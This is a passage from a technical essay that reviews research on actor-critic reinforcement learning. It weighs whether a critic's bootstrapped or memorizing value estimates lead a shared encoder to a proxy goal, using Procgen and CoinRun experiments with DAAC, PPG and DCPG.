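Their Atari experiments isolate bootstrapping better. The researchers recorded a skilled agent playing three games and trained new networks on the recordings. Some networks learned from supervised targets, which were either observed returns or the skilled agent's value estimates, and others learned from their own bootstrapped estimates. After an update for one state, they checked whether the TD error also fell for states up to 30 steps earlier or later. With supervised targets, the error usually fell for states within about ten steps. With bootstrapped targets, the improvement was less than a tenth as large, and with some optimizers the error at neighbouring states rose slightly.

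One of the supervised targets had the same one-step form as a TD target, except that it used the finished agent's estimate of the next state's value. Networks trained on it behaved almost exactly like those trained to copy the finished agent's values. The problem therefore seems to come from estimating the next state's value with a network that is still learning, rather than from looking only one step ahead.

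Bengio and colleagues propose an explanation based on the signs of the errors. Suppose there is no reward, the discount is 1, and a critic predicts 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 for successive states. Each prediction is lower than the next, so one-step TD pushes them all up, and an update that spreads to neighbouring states helps. If the critic predicts 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2 instead, the errors are the same size but their signs alternate. Raising one state's prediction then makes its neighbours' predictions worse if the update spreads to them. In Lyle and colleagues' terms, the second sequence is a constant plus the pattern with eigenvalue $-1$. In MsPacman, networks with both high interference and frequent sign changes earned much less reward.

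If unfinished estimates are the problem, relying on them less should help. Bengio and colleagues tested this by training networks with $\lambda$-returns on recorded MsPacman play. As $\lambda$ approached 1, the gradients for neighbouring states became more similar. This agrees with the rates calculated above, where raising $\lambda$ brings TD learning closer to Monte Carlo. The experiment shows that less bootstrapping leads to more sharing between nearby states, but it did not test whether the resulting agent generalizes better to new environments.

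### Does the argument apply to a single reward at the end?

Lyle and colleagues found their strongest effects in games with frequent rewards, whereas CoinRun and the corner maze give only one reward. The final value function is also smooth along a successful path, since each step towards the coin raises the value by only 0.1%. The theory might therefore seem to explain little about these games.

However, the targets early in training can be much less smooth than the final values. Suppose a lookup-table critic starts with predictions of zero on the two Ninja levels described earlier, which give a reward of 10 after 24 and 50 steps, and the agent always completes the level. A path that runs straight to its end lacks the full set of eigenvectors that the formula above requires, but we can solve the TD equation directly by working backwards from the reward.

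With one-step targets, knowledge of the reward spreads back from the end of the level like a wave. At $t=36$, it has reached the opening of the short level but not that of the long one, and the predictions are about 9.5 and 0.1. With $\lambda=0.95$, the difference is greatest near $t=2.5$, when the predictions are about 6.4 and 3.9. Under Monte Carlo learning, both predictions grow in proportion to their true values, so they never differ by more than 0.25. (These figures are calculations and do not come from any of the papers.)

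So with the same $\lambda$ as the CoinRun agent, bootstrapping can temporarily make the difference between the targets of two similar-looking states about ten times larger than it should be, even when the only reward comes at the end. While that difference lasts, training pushes a network harder to tell the two states apart. The Procgen measurements also suggest that frequent rewards are not essential, because DAAC's critic also had the higher update rank in Heist, where the agent receives a reward only for finishing the level.

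The calculation shows what the targets would look like, but not what a network would learn from them. The targets vary with the distance to the reward, so a network might fit them by learning that distance, which is useful to represent, instead of memorizing states. *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that something like this can happen.

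Li and colleagues study a family of artificial environments in which each episode has a fixed number of stages. The value of an action depends on a hidden quadratic function of the agent's observation, and a small neural network at each stage has to learn this function. In their main example, the agent is rewarded only at the last stage. The network for that stage learns first, and its predictions become the targets for the network at the stage before. Li and colleagues show that the earlier network can learn useful features from these predictions before the predictions are accurate.

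Suppose the later network predicts $c+\beta g$ for one action and $c-\beta g$ for the other, where $g$ is the hidden feature and $\beta$ is a small positive number. The target for the earlier stage uses the better action, so it contains $c+\beta|g|$. In these environments $|g|$ is positively correlated with $g$, so the target carries information about $g$ even when $\beta$ is far from its correct value. As all the networks keep training, the error in the predicted difference between actions shrinks exponentially, apart from errors due to limited data and network size.

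This weakens one step in the case for the first premise. Lyle and colleagues argue that early targets lack the structure a network needs to generalize, but Li and colleagues give an example, with a single reward at the end, where imperfect targets contain that structure from the start. The example doesn't show that bootstrapping is harmless, because Li and colleagues use a separate network for each stage. An update for one state therefore cannot disturb the prediction for the next, which is the kind of interference that concerns Lyle and colleagues. Li and colleagues also collect new episodes for every update, so memorizing old ones would do little to reduce the networks' error. They don't prove anything about memorization or transfer to new levels.

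Lyle and colleagues' theory also assumes a fixed policy, whereas a real agent's policy changes as it learns. In Bengio and colleagues' Atari experiments, updates helped neighbouring states more when an agent learned by playing than when a network learned from recordings of a fixed policy. The benefit was still smaller than with supervised targets. This suggests that a changing policy may reduce the effect of bootstrapping without removing it.

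The evidence makes it likely that bootstrapping from unfinished estimates reduces sharing between states, and that fitting values also contributes. The strength of the effect in the original CoinRun agent is much less certain, because its targets relied less on bootstrapping than one-step targets do, and it trained on far more levels than the 10 used for the update-rank measurements in Procgen.

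## Second premise: does what the critic encodes reach the policy?

Memorizing levels can help a critic even when its targets involve no bootstrapping. In Raileanu and Fergus's Ninja example, the two openings have different values only because one level is longer, so even a critic that learns from exact returns has to recognize the level. The question is whether the features it uses to recognize the level also affect the policy.

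### How much a critic gains by recognizing the level

The two openings differ in value by only about 0.25 when the reward is 10. A critic that can't distinguish them does best by predicting their average, which is wrong by about 0.125 in each level.

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, prove a general version of this. Let $V_z(s)$ be the value of observation $s$ in level $z$, and let $\bar V(s)$ be its average over the levels where the observation occurs. The lowest squared error a critic can reach without knowing the level exceeds the lowest it can reach with that knowledge by

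$$\mathbb{E}\big[(V_z(s)-\bar V(s))^2\big]$$

For the two Ninja openings, this comes to about 0.016, which is tiny compared with the uncertainty about whether the agent will finish. PPO averaged 7.3 out of 10 on its Ninja training levels, so it failed in about 27 per cent of episodes, which gives the reward a variance of nearly 20.

Levels also differ in difficulty, and recognizing a level reduces the critic's error more in this case. If an agent finishes one level 90 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent, their values differ by about 4. Recognizing the level then removes a squared error of about 4, which is 250 times as much as in the example with different lengths. All these figures are calculations from the published scores and settings. Most of the incentive to recognize levels therefore probably comes from levels the agent hasn't mastered, and it should shrink as the agent improves.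 It should also be weaker in CoinRun, where PPO scored 9.4 on 200 training levels.

Critics seem to learn how long their training levels are. Raileanu and Fergus plotted a critic's predictions over an episode in one level each of Ninja, CoinRun, Climber and Jumper. After training on 200 levels, the predictions rose almost linearly from the start of the level, even though the agent could not yet see how far away the end was, but this pattern disappeared after training on 10,000 levels. In Ninja, Climber and Jumper, predictions at the start of different levels also became more similar as the number of training levels grew. The original CoinRun agent trained on 100,000 levels, so its critic probably memorized little about the length of each one.

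### Giving the actor its own network

The obvious remedy is to train two separate networks, but Raileanu and Fergus point to earlier results in which this made agents much worse even on their training levels. The policy loss alone gives the encoder a sparse and noisy signal, while the value loss gives it a denser one. Their agent, DAAC, therefore replaces the value loss in the actor's network with a second prediction task. The actor's network maximizes

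$$J(\theta)=J_\pi(\theta)+\alpha_s S(\theta)-\alpha_a\big(A_\theta(s_t,a_t)-\hat A_t\big)^2$$

where $J_\pi$ is the PPO policy objective, $S$ is the entropy bonus, and $\hat A_t$ is the estimated advantage of the action taken. A separate critic supplies the value estimates that go into $\hat A_t$, and its loss never changes the actor's weights.

Advantages depend much less on the length of the level than values do. An agent that wastes one step at the start loses about 0.0098 in expected reward in the short Ninja level and about 0.0095 in the long one. The two advantages differ by 0.00025, which works out to a thousandth of the difference between the two values, so identifying the level would barely help the actor's encoder predict them.

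A second version, IDAAC, also trains the encoder to hide how far the agent has come. A small network called a discriminator, $D$, receives the features $f_i$ and $f_j$ of two observations from the same episode and estimates the probability that the first came earlier. The encoder minimizes

$$L_E=-\tfrac12\log D(f_i,f_j)-\tfrac12\log\big(1-D(f_i,f_j)\big)$$

This loss is lowest when the discriminator outputs 0.5, which means it can't predict from the features which observation came first. Such features also can't reveal how many steps remain.

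Raileanu and Fergus trained agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game and tested them on new ones. With PPO's score set to 100 in every game, DAAC averaged 162.3 on new levels and IDAAC averaged 163.7. In CoinRun, PPO scored 8.6 on new levels, DAAC scored 9.2 and IDAAC scored 9.4.

Not all of this gain comes from less overfitting, because DAAC also averaged 131.0 on the training levels. In Ninja, the game that motivated the method, PPO scored 7.3 in training and 5.9 on new levels, while DAAC scored 8.8 and 6.8. DAAC did better on both, but its score dropped by 2.0 points on new levels, compared with 1.4 for PPO.

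When Moon and colleagues ran DAAC with the same settings in every game, it averaged 136.7 on new levels and 104.4 on the training levels. This smaller gain is better evidence that the method reduces overfitting, because training performance barely changed. However, BigFish accounts for about 22 of the 37 points gained on new levels (calculated from their scores).

Raileanu and Fergus also tested whether the value loss itself is harmful. One variant kept DAAC's separate critic but had the actor's network predict values instead of advantages. Another used a single network to predict both values and advantages. DAAC did better than both variants in most games, on training levels as well as new ones. Predicting values therefore seems to be a worse second task for the actor than predicting advantages, but the variants' lower training scores suggest that memorization isn't the only reason.

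DAAC's critic probably learned from bootstrapped targets, although the equation in the paper's main text defines its target as the full discounted reward for the rest of the episode, which is a Monte Carlo target. Lyle and colleagues treat the critic as a TD learner when they measure its update rank, and the DAAC paper's appendix supports that reading. According to the appendix, all the agents build on an existing PPO implementation, with $\lambda=0.95$ and segments of 256 steps. Moon and colleagues build on the same implementation, and their value target is a $\lambda$-return. The type of target matters for explaining the critic's high update rank, but the incentive to recognize levels exists with either one.

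### Does the policy use the level features?

Better scores with separate networks don't show that the shared encoder's level features had influenced the policy. Raileanu and Fergus came closest to testing this when they gave 1,000 observations from training levels ten alternative backgrounds each. The background has no effect on the game, so a policy that ignores it should choose each action with the same probability whichever background is shown.

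Raileanu and Fergus ran the test in Ninja, Jumper and Climber. The features of PPO's shared encoder changed more than those of DAAC and IDAAC, which fits the claim that value prediction makes an encoder sensitive to the background. However, the policies did not differ significantly in how much they changed. Raileanu and Fergus consider the policy result inconclusive because several Procgen actions have the same effect, so a policy can shift probability between them without behaving differently. The experiment therefore supports the claim about what the encoder contains, but not the further claim that the policy acts on it.

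Their other evidence is a correlation across PPO agents trained on between 200 and 10,000 levels. In most games, agents with a higher value loss did better on new levels. They interpret this to mean that a shared network can fit the values accurately only by relying on features that don't generalize. But the number of training levels could produce the same correlation even if the critic has no effect on the policy's features, because more levels make the values harder to fit and also give the policy more varied experience.

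### Measuring level information in the encoder

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured more directly what the encoders contain. To explain why an actor and a critic might need different features, they use the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The agent accepts or rejects each part, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective one.

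An ideal actor's encoder needs only two feature states, one for parts to accept and one for parts to reject, while an ideal critic's encoder has to distinguish every possible value. Because the value depends on how many parts remain, an actor given only the critic's features couldn't tell good parts from bad ones. Level information could also mislead a policy in this example. The policy might learn that three parts on the line mean level 1, and that it should reject the triangle in level 1. That rule fails in any other level with three parts.

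To measure this kind of information, Garcin and colleagues use *mutual information*, which indicates how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y)=H(X)+H(Y)-H(X,Y)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. They trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game, some with an encoder shared by the actor and critic and some with separate encoders. After training, they sampled 4,096 time steps from each agent's play and estimated four kinds of information in the features. The table gives the change in each from shared to separate encoders.

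| What the features reveal | Actor's encoder | Critic's encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The return that will follow | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the agent took between two successive observations | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two observations are successive | −96% | +324% |

The first row supports part of the second premise. A shared encoder contained more information about the level than a separate actor's encoder, and the critic's encoder contained the most. So sharing an encoder with the critic gives the policy level information it would not otherwise have.

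Separation may not be the only cause, though. The agents with a shared encoder trained on each batch of experience three times. With separate encoders, the actor trained on each batch once and the critic nine times, which gave the actor less opportunity to memorize and the critic more.

Garcin and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to care about level information. If $n$ is the number of training levels and all values lie between $-D/2$ and $D/2$, they state that the average return on the training levels exceeds the average over all levels by at most

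$$\sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{n}\,I(Z_A;L)}$$

where $Z_A$ stands for the actor's features and $L$ for the level. This seems to promise that an actor whose features reveal less about the level will have a smaller generalization gap.

However, the bound can't hold for the quantity they measured. The identity of one level out of 200 contains at most $\ln 200$, or about 5.3, units of information. In a game where values reach 10, the formula would then limit the gap to about 4.6 for any agent. But an agent could memorize a winning sequence of actions for each of the 200 levels and stand still in every other level, which would give a gap of 10. The earlier theorem they start from concerns the information that a policy carries about its training levels, which appears to be a different and potentially much larger quantity. Their measurements still usefully describe what the encoders contain but don't limit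 how badly an agent can generalize.

Their results also cast doubt on the need for DAAC's advantage loss. PPO with separate encoders and no second prediction task outperformed shared PPO on both training and test levels, and adding advantage prediction made no noticeable difference. A shared network with four times as many parameters still did worse than separate ones, so the improvement didn't come from having a larger network.

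### A separate critic still affects what the actor learns

The table's second row shows that the separate actor's encoder contained 37 per cent more information about future returns than the shared encoder, which is surprising because no value loss had trained it. The critic could now influence the actor only through the advantage estimates. Garcin and colleagues consider two explanations. The actor might have become better at extracting value information from its observations, or the policy might have led the agent to places where the screen contains more information about the return.

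To distinguish the two, they compared the value information in the actor's features with that in the observations. The shared encoder captured 89.3 per cent of the available value information and the separate actor's encoder captured 90.1 per cent, which is not a significant difference. The actor's features contained more value information than before because the observations did.

Garcin and colleagues conclude that the critic biases the policy towards collecting data that makes the critic's own task easier. Experiments that changed only the critic's training support this. When they gave the critic an extra task that groups observations by how similar their values are, the agent's observations contained more information about returns in most cases. When they gave it the task of predicting how the game responds to actions, the observations generally revealed more about which action the agent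 had taken.

The 37 per cent increase is weaker evidence for this bias than the experiments with extra tasks. Agents with separate encoders also played better, and the return may be easier to predict when an agent succeeds more consistently. Some of the increase could therefore come from better play rather than from a bias towards observations that suit the critic.

Changing a separate critic can affect how much information about the level is in the actor's features. With the task based on value similarity, the share of available level information in the actor's encoder rose from 52.3 to 60.4 per cent, though the two networks shared no weights. The policy does not choose which level it plays, and the amount of level information in the observations hardly changed, so data collection doesn't readily explain the rise. The actor seems to have extracted more of the information that was already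 in the observations. Separating the encoders therefore stops the value loss from directly changing the actor's features, but the critic can still influence them indirectly.

### Agents that learn from values and generalize better

Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG), an algorithm that builds on PPO, deliberately adds value features to the actor's encoder and generalizes much better than PPO. If those features harmed the policy, adding them should make generalization worse.

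PPG has separate encoders for the actor and critic and alternates between two phases. In the policy phase, it trains both networks much as PPO does and stores the experience. After 32 rounds, an auxiliary phase trains an extra head on the actor's encoder to predict values from all the stored experience. A penalty on changes in the action probabilities keeps the policy as it was on those observations while the encoder's features change.

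Moon and colleagues found that PPG averaged 160.3 on new Procgen levels, on a scale where PPO again scores 100. Garcin and colleagues found that PPG's actor encoder captured 75.5 per cent of the available level information, compared with 65.2 per cent for shared PPO. PPG's policy therefore did better on new levels even though its encoder captured more information about the level.

Garcin and colleagues explain this by the amount and variety of experience behind each value update. They distinguish two kinds of value information in an encoder:

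$$I(Z;V)=I(Z;V\mid L)+\big[I(Z;L)-I(Z;L\mid V)\big]$$

The first term on the right is information about value that remains useful when the level is already known, such as how close an enemy is. The bracketed term is the information that comes from recognizing the level. A PPO batch contains 16,384 time steps, and PPG's auxiliary batch contains 32 times as many. The larger batch covers more levels and situations, so training on it should favor features that help predict value across all of them over features that work in only one level.

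They tested this by changing the auxiliary batch size while keeping the number of gradient updates the same. The level information in PPG's actor came mostly from the additional updates, whatever the batch size. The actor's performance and value information increased only when the batches were large and diverse. This fits the explanation, although the test measures total value information and not the two parts separately.

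Training the actor's encoder on values can therefore help or harm generalization, depending on the data. The original CoinRun agent used PPO, which trains on the smaller batches, and this favours the second premise. But the agent also had 100,000 training levels, so its batches were probably more varied than those in the experiments with 200 levels.

### Stiffness and delayed critic updates

Moon and colleagues approach the same problem by asking how well a critic generalizes between states. They measure *stiffness*, which is the cosine of the angle between the gradients $g(s)$ and $g(s')$ of the value loss for two states:

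$$\rho(s,s')=\frac{g(s)\cdot g(s')}{\lVert g(s)\rVert\,\lVert g(s')\rVert}$$

If the stiffness between two states is high, a small update that reduces the error for one also reduces it for the other. Low stiffness, like a high update rank, suggests that the network treats states separately. Moon and colleagues trained PPG agents on 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 levels of each Procgen game and averaged the stiffness over all pairs in samples of 16,384 states. In most games, stiffness fell as the number of levels rose.

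They conclude that a critic trained on more levels relies more on memorization, because it gets less experience of each one. This seems to conflict with Raileanu and Fergus, who found less evidence of memorization with more levels. The two studies cover different numbers of levels, so both could be right if memorization increases up to a few hundred levels and decreases once there are too many to remember.

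The fall in stiffness may also have a simpler cause, which is that adding levels makes the signs of the critic's prediction errors more mixed. The gradient of the loss is the prediction error multiplied by the gradient of the prediction, so stiffness changes sign when the errors for two states have opposite signs. If a critic overestimates some levels and underestimates others, average stiffness falls even if the network represents all the states in the same way.

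Moon and colleagues then tried to make the critic generalize more. Their algorithm, Delayed-Critic Policy Gradient (DCPG), returns to a single shared encoder. During the policy phase, it trains the policy and penalizes any change in the critic's predictions. It trains the critic on new value targets only in the auxiliary phase, using experience from all 32 preceding rounds.

DCPG's critic had higher stiffness than PPG's at every number of levels in 12 of the 16 games, and the agent averaged 184.5 on new levels. To test whether the delayed updates improved the features, Moon and colleagues added a second critic with its own encoder. This critic trained like PPG's and supplied the advantage estimates, so the delayed critic could help the policy only by shaping the shared encoder. This version averaged 174.4, still better than PPG's average, so the delayed value loss seems to give the actor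 more useful features.

The next table combines Moon and colleagues' test scores with Garcin and colleagues' measurements of level information. The comparison is approximate because each group used its own implementations. The level information for DAAC comes from an agent of the same design, with separate encoders and advantage prediction.

| Agent | What trains the actor's encoder besides the policy loss | Share of available level information | Average score on new levels | CoinRun score on new levels |
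|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, shared encoder | Values, in small batches | 65.2% | 100 | 8.8 |
| DAAC | Advantages | 53.2% | 136.7 | 9.3 |
| PPG | Values, in large batches | 75.5% | 160.3 | 8.9 |
| DCPG | Values, in large batches | 77.6% | 184.5 | 8.5 |

Across all the games, the two agents with the most level information had the highest scores, so level information in the encoder does not by itself lead to poor generalization. Only CoinRun fits the original worry, because DAAC did best there and DCPG did no better than PPO. The differences in CoinRun are small, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.4 over ten runs, but CoinRun is also the game with the best-known proxy goal.

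### Telling only the critic which level it is in

Liu and colleagues argue that a critic that recognizes levels can also help the actor, because one that can't gives it misleading advantage estimates. If the critic predicts the average value for the two Ninja openings, every action looks about 0.125 better than it is in the short level and 0.125 worse in the long one. A wasted step lowers the value by only about 0.01, so the calculated error is more than ten times larger than the difference the actor has to learn from.

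The error is the same for every action in a given state, so it cancels out over many samples. But each update uses only the action the agent took, so the error can make the update reinforce a poor action or discourage a good one. Liu and colleagues study this in bandits, simple problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among a few options with fixed rewards. They prove that the policy still reaches the best option eventually, but that occasional updates keep making it worse. With an exact value for each environment, these harmful updates eventually stop.

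They then gave the critic, but not the actor, an index number for the current level. One version adjusted the critic's features separately for each level, and another gave each level its own output head. They trained on 200 levels of each Procgen game and tested on 600 new ones. The first version improved the average return on new levels by 21.2 per cent and the second by 40.8 per cent.

In 11 of the 16 games, both versions also ended with a lower value loss than the ordinary critic. So with the number of training levels fixed, more accurate values went with better generalization in most games. This weakens Raileanu and Fergus's interpretation of their correlation, which came from agents trained on different numbers of levels.

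The size of the improvement is uncertain because the ordinary agent was weak. It scored 5.76 on new CoinRun levels and the version with separate heads scored 6.80, whereas PPO scored 8.6 and 8.8 in the other two studies. Some of the gain may come from correcting a problem that a better-trained agent wouldn't have.

Liu and colleagues also tried giving the index to the actor in BipedalWalker, a game in which a two-legged robot crosses rough terrain. Returns collapsed on both the training terrains and new ones. An actor that had just memorized its terrains would still have done well in training, so the failure must involve more than overfitting.

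If the actor and critic shared an encoder in the Procgen runs, the level index would also have reduced the need for that encoder to recognize levels by their appearance, which would fit the second premise. If they had separate encoders, the improvement would have to come through the advantage estimates, as Liu and colleagues propose. In either case, giving the critic the exact level did not make it less useful for training the actor.

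## Third premise: would a memorizing critic produce a proxy goal?

Memorization alone should lead to capability failure, because a feature that identifies one level doesn't help the agent in new ones. A proxy goal such as "go right" does carry over to new levels, so something besides memorization must explain why a memorizing network would competently pursue the wrong goal.

### Three agents and a moved coin

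Suppose a new CoinRun level has a pit, then a buzzsaw, then a coin on a ledge halfway along, and finally the end wall.

An agent that has memorized its training levels recognizes the background from a level where the pit came a little later, so it jumps too late and falls in, wherever the coin is. An agent that goes right and reacts to hazards as they appear clears the pit and the saw, runs under the ledge and ends up against the wall. An agent that pursues coins gets past the same hazards but climbs to the ledge.

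| What the policy relies on | Training levels | New levels, coin at the end | New levels, coin moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of particular levels | Succeeds | Often dies or gets stuck | Often dies or gets stuck |
| "Go right" | Succeeds | Succeeds | Plays well but runs past the coin |
| The coin | Succeeds | Succeeds | Gets the coin |

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports the test in the third column. Two agents trained on 100 levels completed nearly all of those levels but only 62 and 64 per cent of new ones. The critic based its predictions on irrelevant background objects. Those predictions rose smoothly through each level, which suggests that the critic had memorized the number of steps left. Agents trained on 100,000 levels completed more than 99 per cent of both training and new levels.

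The agent that ran past moved coins had also trained on 100,000 levels and played them competently, which puts it in the second row of the table. But even the agents trained on 100 levels finished most new levels, so a network can hold both memorized details and general skills. The third premise could still be true if the details influence which general rule the network learns, or if value regression favours the wrong rule in some other way.

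### Memorized features could crowd out the coin

If the value loss fills the encoder's limited capacity with features that tell levels apart, there may be too little left for a feature that detects coins in any position, and the policy would have to rely on "go right" instead. This explanation does involve memorization. It assumes that the encoder is short of capacity and that the shortage affects coin detection more than detection of pits and saws, which the agent still avoids.

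Some evidence suggests that value learning can make a network less able to fit new targets. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks on a series of 30 unrelated target functions, using 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Small networks became worse at fitting each new function within a fixed amount of training, while networks with about a million parameters became better. The researchers then trained value-learning agents from various points in Atari training to fit random targets. In most games, agents from later in training were modestly worse at this.

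These results are about whether a network can still learn something new after its targets have changed many times. Memorizing levels is one possible reason a network loses that ability, but the experiments did not isolate it, and none of them used PPO or CoinRun.

Langosco and colleagues trained some agents with a few randomly placed coins, and this more direct evidence counts against a shortage of encoder capacity. Those agents learned to pursue coins with the same kind of network and value loss, so the encoder could represent the coin when the reward depended on it. But they saw randomly placed coins from the start of training, so the result doesn't rule out that the encoder could lose capacity during training, making coins harder to learn later.

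Proxy goals also appear where detecting the target takes almost no capacity. In the corner maze that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built, the agent receives three grids of zeros and ones instead of a picture. One grid is all zeros except for a 1 at the position of the cheese. The agent still went to the corner when few training levels had the cheese outside the corner.

### The value loss could favour the end of the level

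Value regression might encourage a proxy without any memorization. A critic needs features that predict return, and in CoinRun being near the end of the level predicts it well, because few hazards remain and the reward is close once the wall at the end of the level comes into view. The value loss would then train the shared encoder to represent the wall or the agent's position, and the actor could come to rely on those features.

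A critic can make the same predictions in training from either the wall or the coin, so this argument assumes that the wall is easier for the critic to learn. It might be easier because a long wall covers far more of the screen than a coin does. But that would also make the wall easier to learn through the policy loss, so the value loss has a distinct role in the argument only if the critic needs the wall and the actor does not.

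That condition probably holds in CoinRun, but it creates another difficulty. The best action is usually to keep moving right, both in the middle of a level and next to the wall, and an actor can follow this rule without representing the wall. The value loss could explain why the encoder has a wall feature, but the actor's proxy goal doesn't require that feature.

The corner maze suits this explanation better. The actor needs its own position to reach the corner from anywhere in a maze, and the critic needs the distance to the corner to predict the discounted reward. Both losses would train the encoder to represent position, so it is still unclear whether the value loss adds anything that the policy loss would not.

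### Early targets could draw attention to the wall

A third possibility depends on when the network learns each feature. Early in training, the critic's predictions are near zero, and the only large targets come from the last steps of the few episodes in which the agent happens to reach the coin. The encoder may learn whatever best distinguishes those steps from the rest of the level. If this is the wall, learning it removes most of the critic's error, leaving little error to make the network learn about the coin.

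The type of target affects how strongly the early signal is concentrated at the end. Suppose the critic predicts zero everywhere and the agent gets its first reward of 10. With the CoinRun agent's settings, the target for a state $k$ steps before the reward is

$$10\times(0.999\times 0.95)^k$$

The table compares this with the other kinds of target. All the figures are calculations from the published settings, before any normalization of rewards.

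| Steps before the reward | One-step TD | $\lambda$-return, $\lambda=0.95$ | Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 5.9 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 0 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.7 | 9.5 |

Bootstrapping thus ties the first targets much more closely to the end of the level. With Monte Carlo targets, a state 50 steps away would get nearly the same target as the last state, and the appearance of the wall would explain less of the difference between successful and unsuccessful episodes.

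The explanation assumes that the network learns to detect the wall before the coin, although both are on the screen in these states, and that this first useful feature stays dominant after the critic's predictions have spread back through the level. It does not require memorization, because the wall looks much the same in every level. Lyle and colleagues also propose that early targets have a lasting effect, but the effect they describe is weaker generalization between states, whereas here the early targets would produce a feature that generalizes very well.

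Giving the actor and critic separate encoders might not remove the problem either. While the critic predicts zero, the estimated advantage of an action equals the value target, so the policy loss concentrates on the same last steps. The actor would therefore receive much the same signal early in training.

### What the CoinRun critic values

Langosco and colleagues tested whether the critic had learned to value the coin. They took 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view, and compared the critic's average value predictions. The critic gave much higher values at the end of the level than elsewhere. A visible coin made no significant difference at any stage.

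The critic had therefore learned a proxy of its own. Its error looks like the result of a learned shortcut, not memorization, because its predictions followed a rule about the end of the level that held on average over many images.

Making the end wall permeable tested whether the actor was pursuing what the critic valued. In a typical episode, the critic's prediction peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall. An agent that sought the states its critic valued most should have stayed there, or come back after passing through. Instead, the actor reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. The true rate of stopping, calculated from these 114 trials, is probably below about 3 per cent.

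Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor learned to move right while the critic learned to value the wall, and that the two networks must have different inductive biases. They add that such a difference could cause goal misgeneralization even if a critic had learned the true values. These conclusions count against the simplest version of the third premise, in which the critic learns a wrong goal and the actor copies it.

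The test is weaker evidence about how the actor learned its rule. During training, an actor just left of the wall reached the coin by going right, and the episode then ended. An actor that had learned to approach the wall by pressing right would never have practised turning back, so it would also pass through a permeable wall. The experiment therefore shows that the actor doesn't reliably seek the states the critic values most, but the wall may still influence its decisions.

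It also leaves open whether the actor uses features that the critic's loss helped to create. The paper's appendix confirms that the actor and critic shared an encoder, so the value loss helped to train the actor's features. The two could still have different goals, because their output layers can use the same features differently.

An experiment by Hilton and colleagues shows how much a policy and its critic can have in common. In their CoinRun agent, the two shared every layer except the final outputs. Among the features that affected the agent's value predictions, they found one that responded to buzzsaws. They then edited the weights so that later layers could no longer use it. Failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37 per cent of levels to 12.76 per cent, while failures caused by other hazards hardly changed.

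The actor evidently relied on a feature that the critic also used. But an actor needs to detect buzzsaws anyway, so the policy loss alone might have produced the feature. The result shows that the actor and critic can share features, but not that the actor needed the value loss to learn them.

### What attribution maps can show

Langosco and colleagues used an attribution method to estimate which parts of the image contributed most to the critic's predictions. They calculated how sensitive the predicted value was to a small change in each pixel. In both training and test levels, it was highly sensitive to the end wall and occasionally to the coin, enemies and buzzsaws. The sign of the effect was hard to interpret, so the researchers used only its size. They concluded that the wall seemed more important than the coin, though the coin might still matter somewhat.

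Earlier maps by Hilton and colleagues had seemed more favourable to the coin. Their agent had a feature that responded strongly to coins, and coins usually raised the predicted value. At one point, a yellow-brown shape in the background next to a wall apparently passed for a coin, and the prediction jumped from 95 to 98 per cent for a single step. (Their critic in effect predicts the discounted probability of finishing the level.)

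Coins and long walls appear together at the end of every ordinary level, which makes such maps ambiguous. Hilton and colleagues give an example in which the prediction should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. A network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both networks would make the same prediction in training. If we removed the coin, the first would still add 1 point and the second would subtract 1. Only images that show one object without the other can distinguish the two networks, and the comparison with and without a coin used such images.

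The team that ran the CoinRun experiments had also applied Hilton's tools to levels with moved coins. They found that the coin generally no longer raised the predicted value, and that no single feature seemed to detect coins in every context. The agent that Hilton's group had published also ran past the coin, even though it had a coin feature.

Jacob Hilton, who led the work on the tools, agreed that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but he pointed out several limits of the analysis. The published agent had learned on an older version of CoinRun, which displays the agent's speed in the corner of the screen. The test levels came from a newer version without this display, so they were less familiar to the agent than the researchers had intended. The researchers had also used the moved-coin levels both to choose which features to examine and to measure their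 effects, so they could have excluded a coin feature with a weak effect before measuring it.

Hilton's other point bears on whether the encoder had the capacity to represent the coin. A coin feature might contribute less to the value because it responds less to coins in unusual places or because later layers give it less weight, and he thought a mixture was likely. If the feature still responds to coins in unusual places, the encoder represents the coin but the agent doesn't use it, which would count against crowding out. If the feature responds only to coins next to a wall, the encoder never learned to recognize coins in general. Crowding out could cause that, but so could training in which coins never appeared anywhere else.

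### More levels or different levels?

The strongest evidence about memorization comes from comparing two changes to the training levels. Adding ordinary levels greatly reduces memorization, as shown by the rise in performance on new levels from about 63 to 99 per cent, but agents trained on 100,000 ordinary levels still run past moved coins. Moving the coin in 2 per cent of levels largely corrects the goal, even though the number of levels, and presumably most of the incentive to memorize them, stays the same.

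Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a definition that explains why ordinary levels don't help. A level $z$ is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true one:

$$\arg\max_{\pi}V_z^{\text{proxy}}(\pi)\subseteq\arg\max_{\pi}V_z^{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

Such a level can never penalize a policy for pursuing the proxy optimally. If the coin is always at the end, even a hundred million levels provide no evidence against running to the end. More levels can teach the agent to handle unfamiliar pits without affecting its choice of goal.

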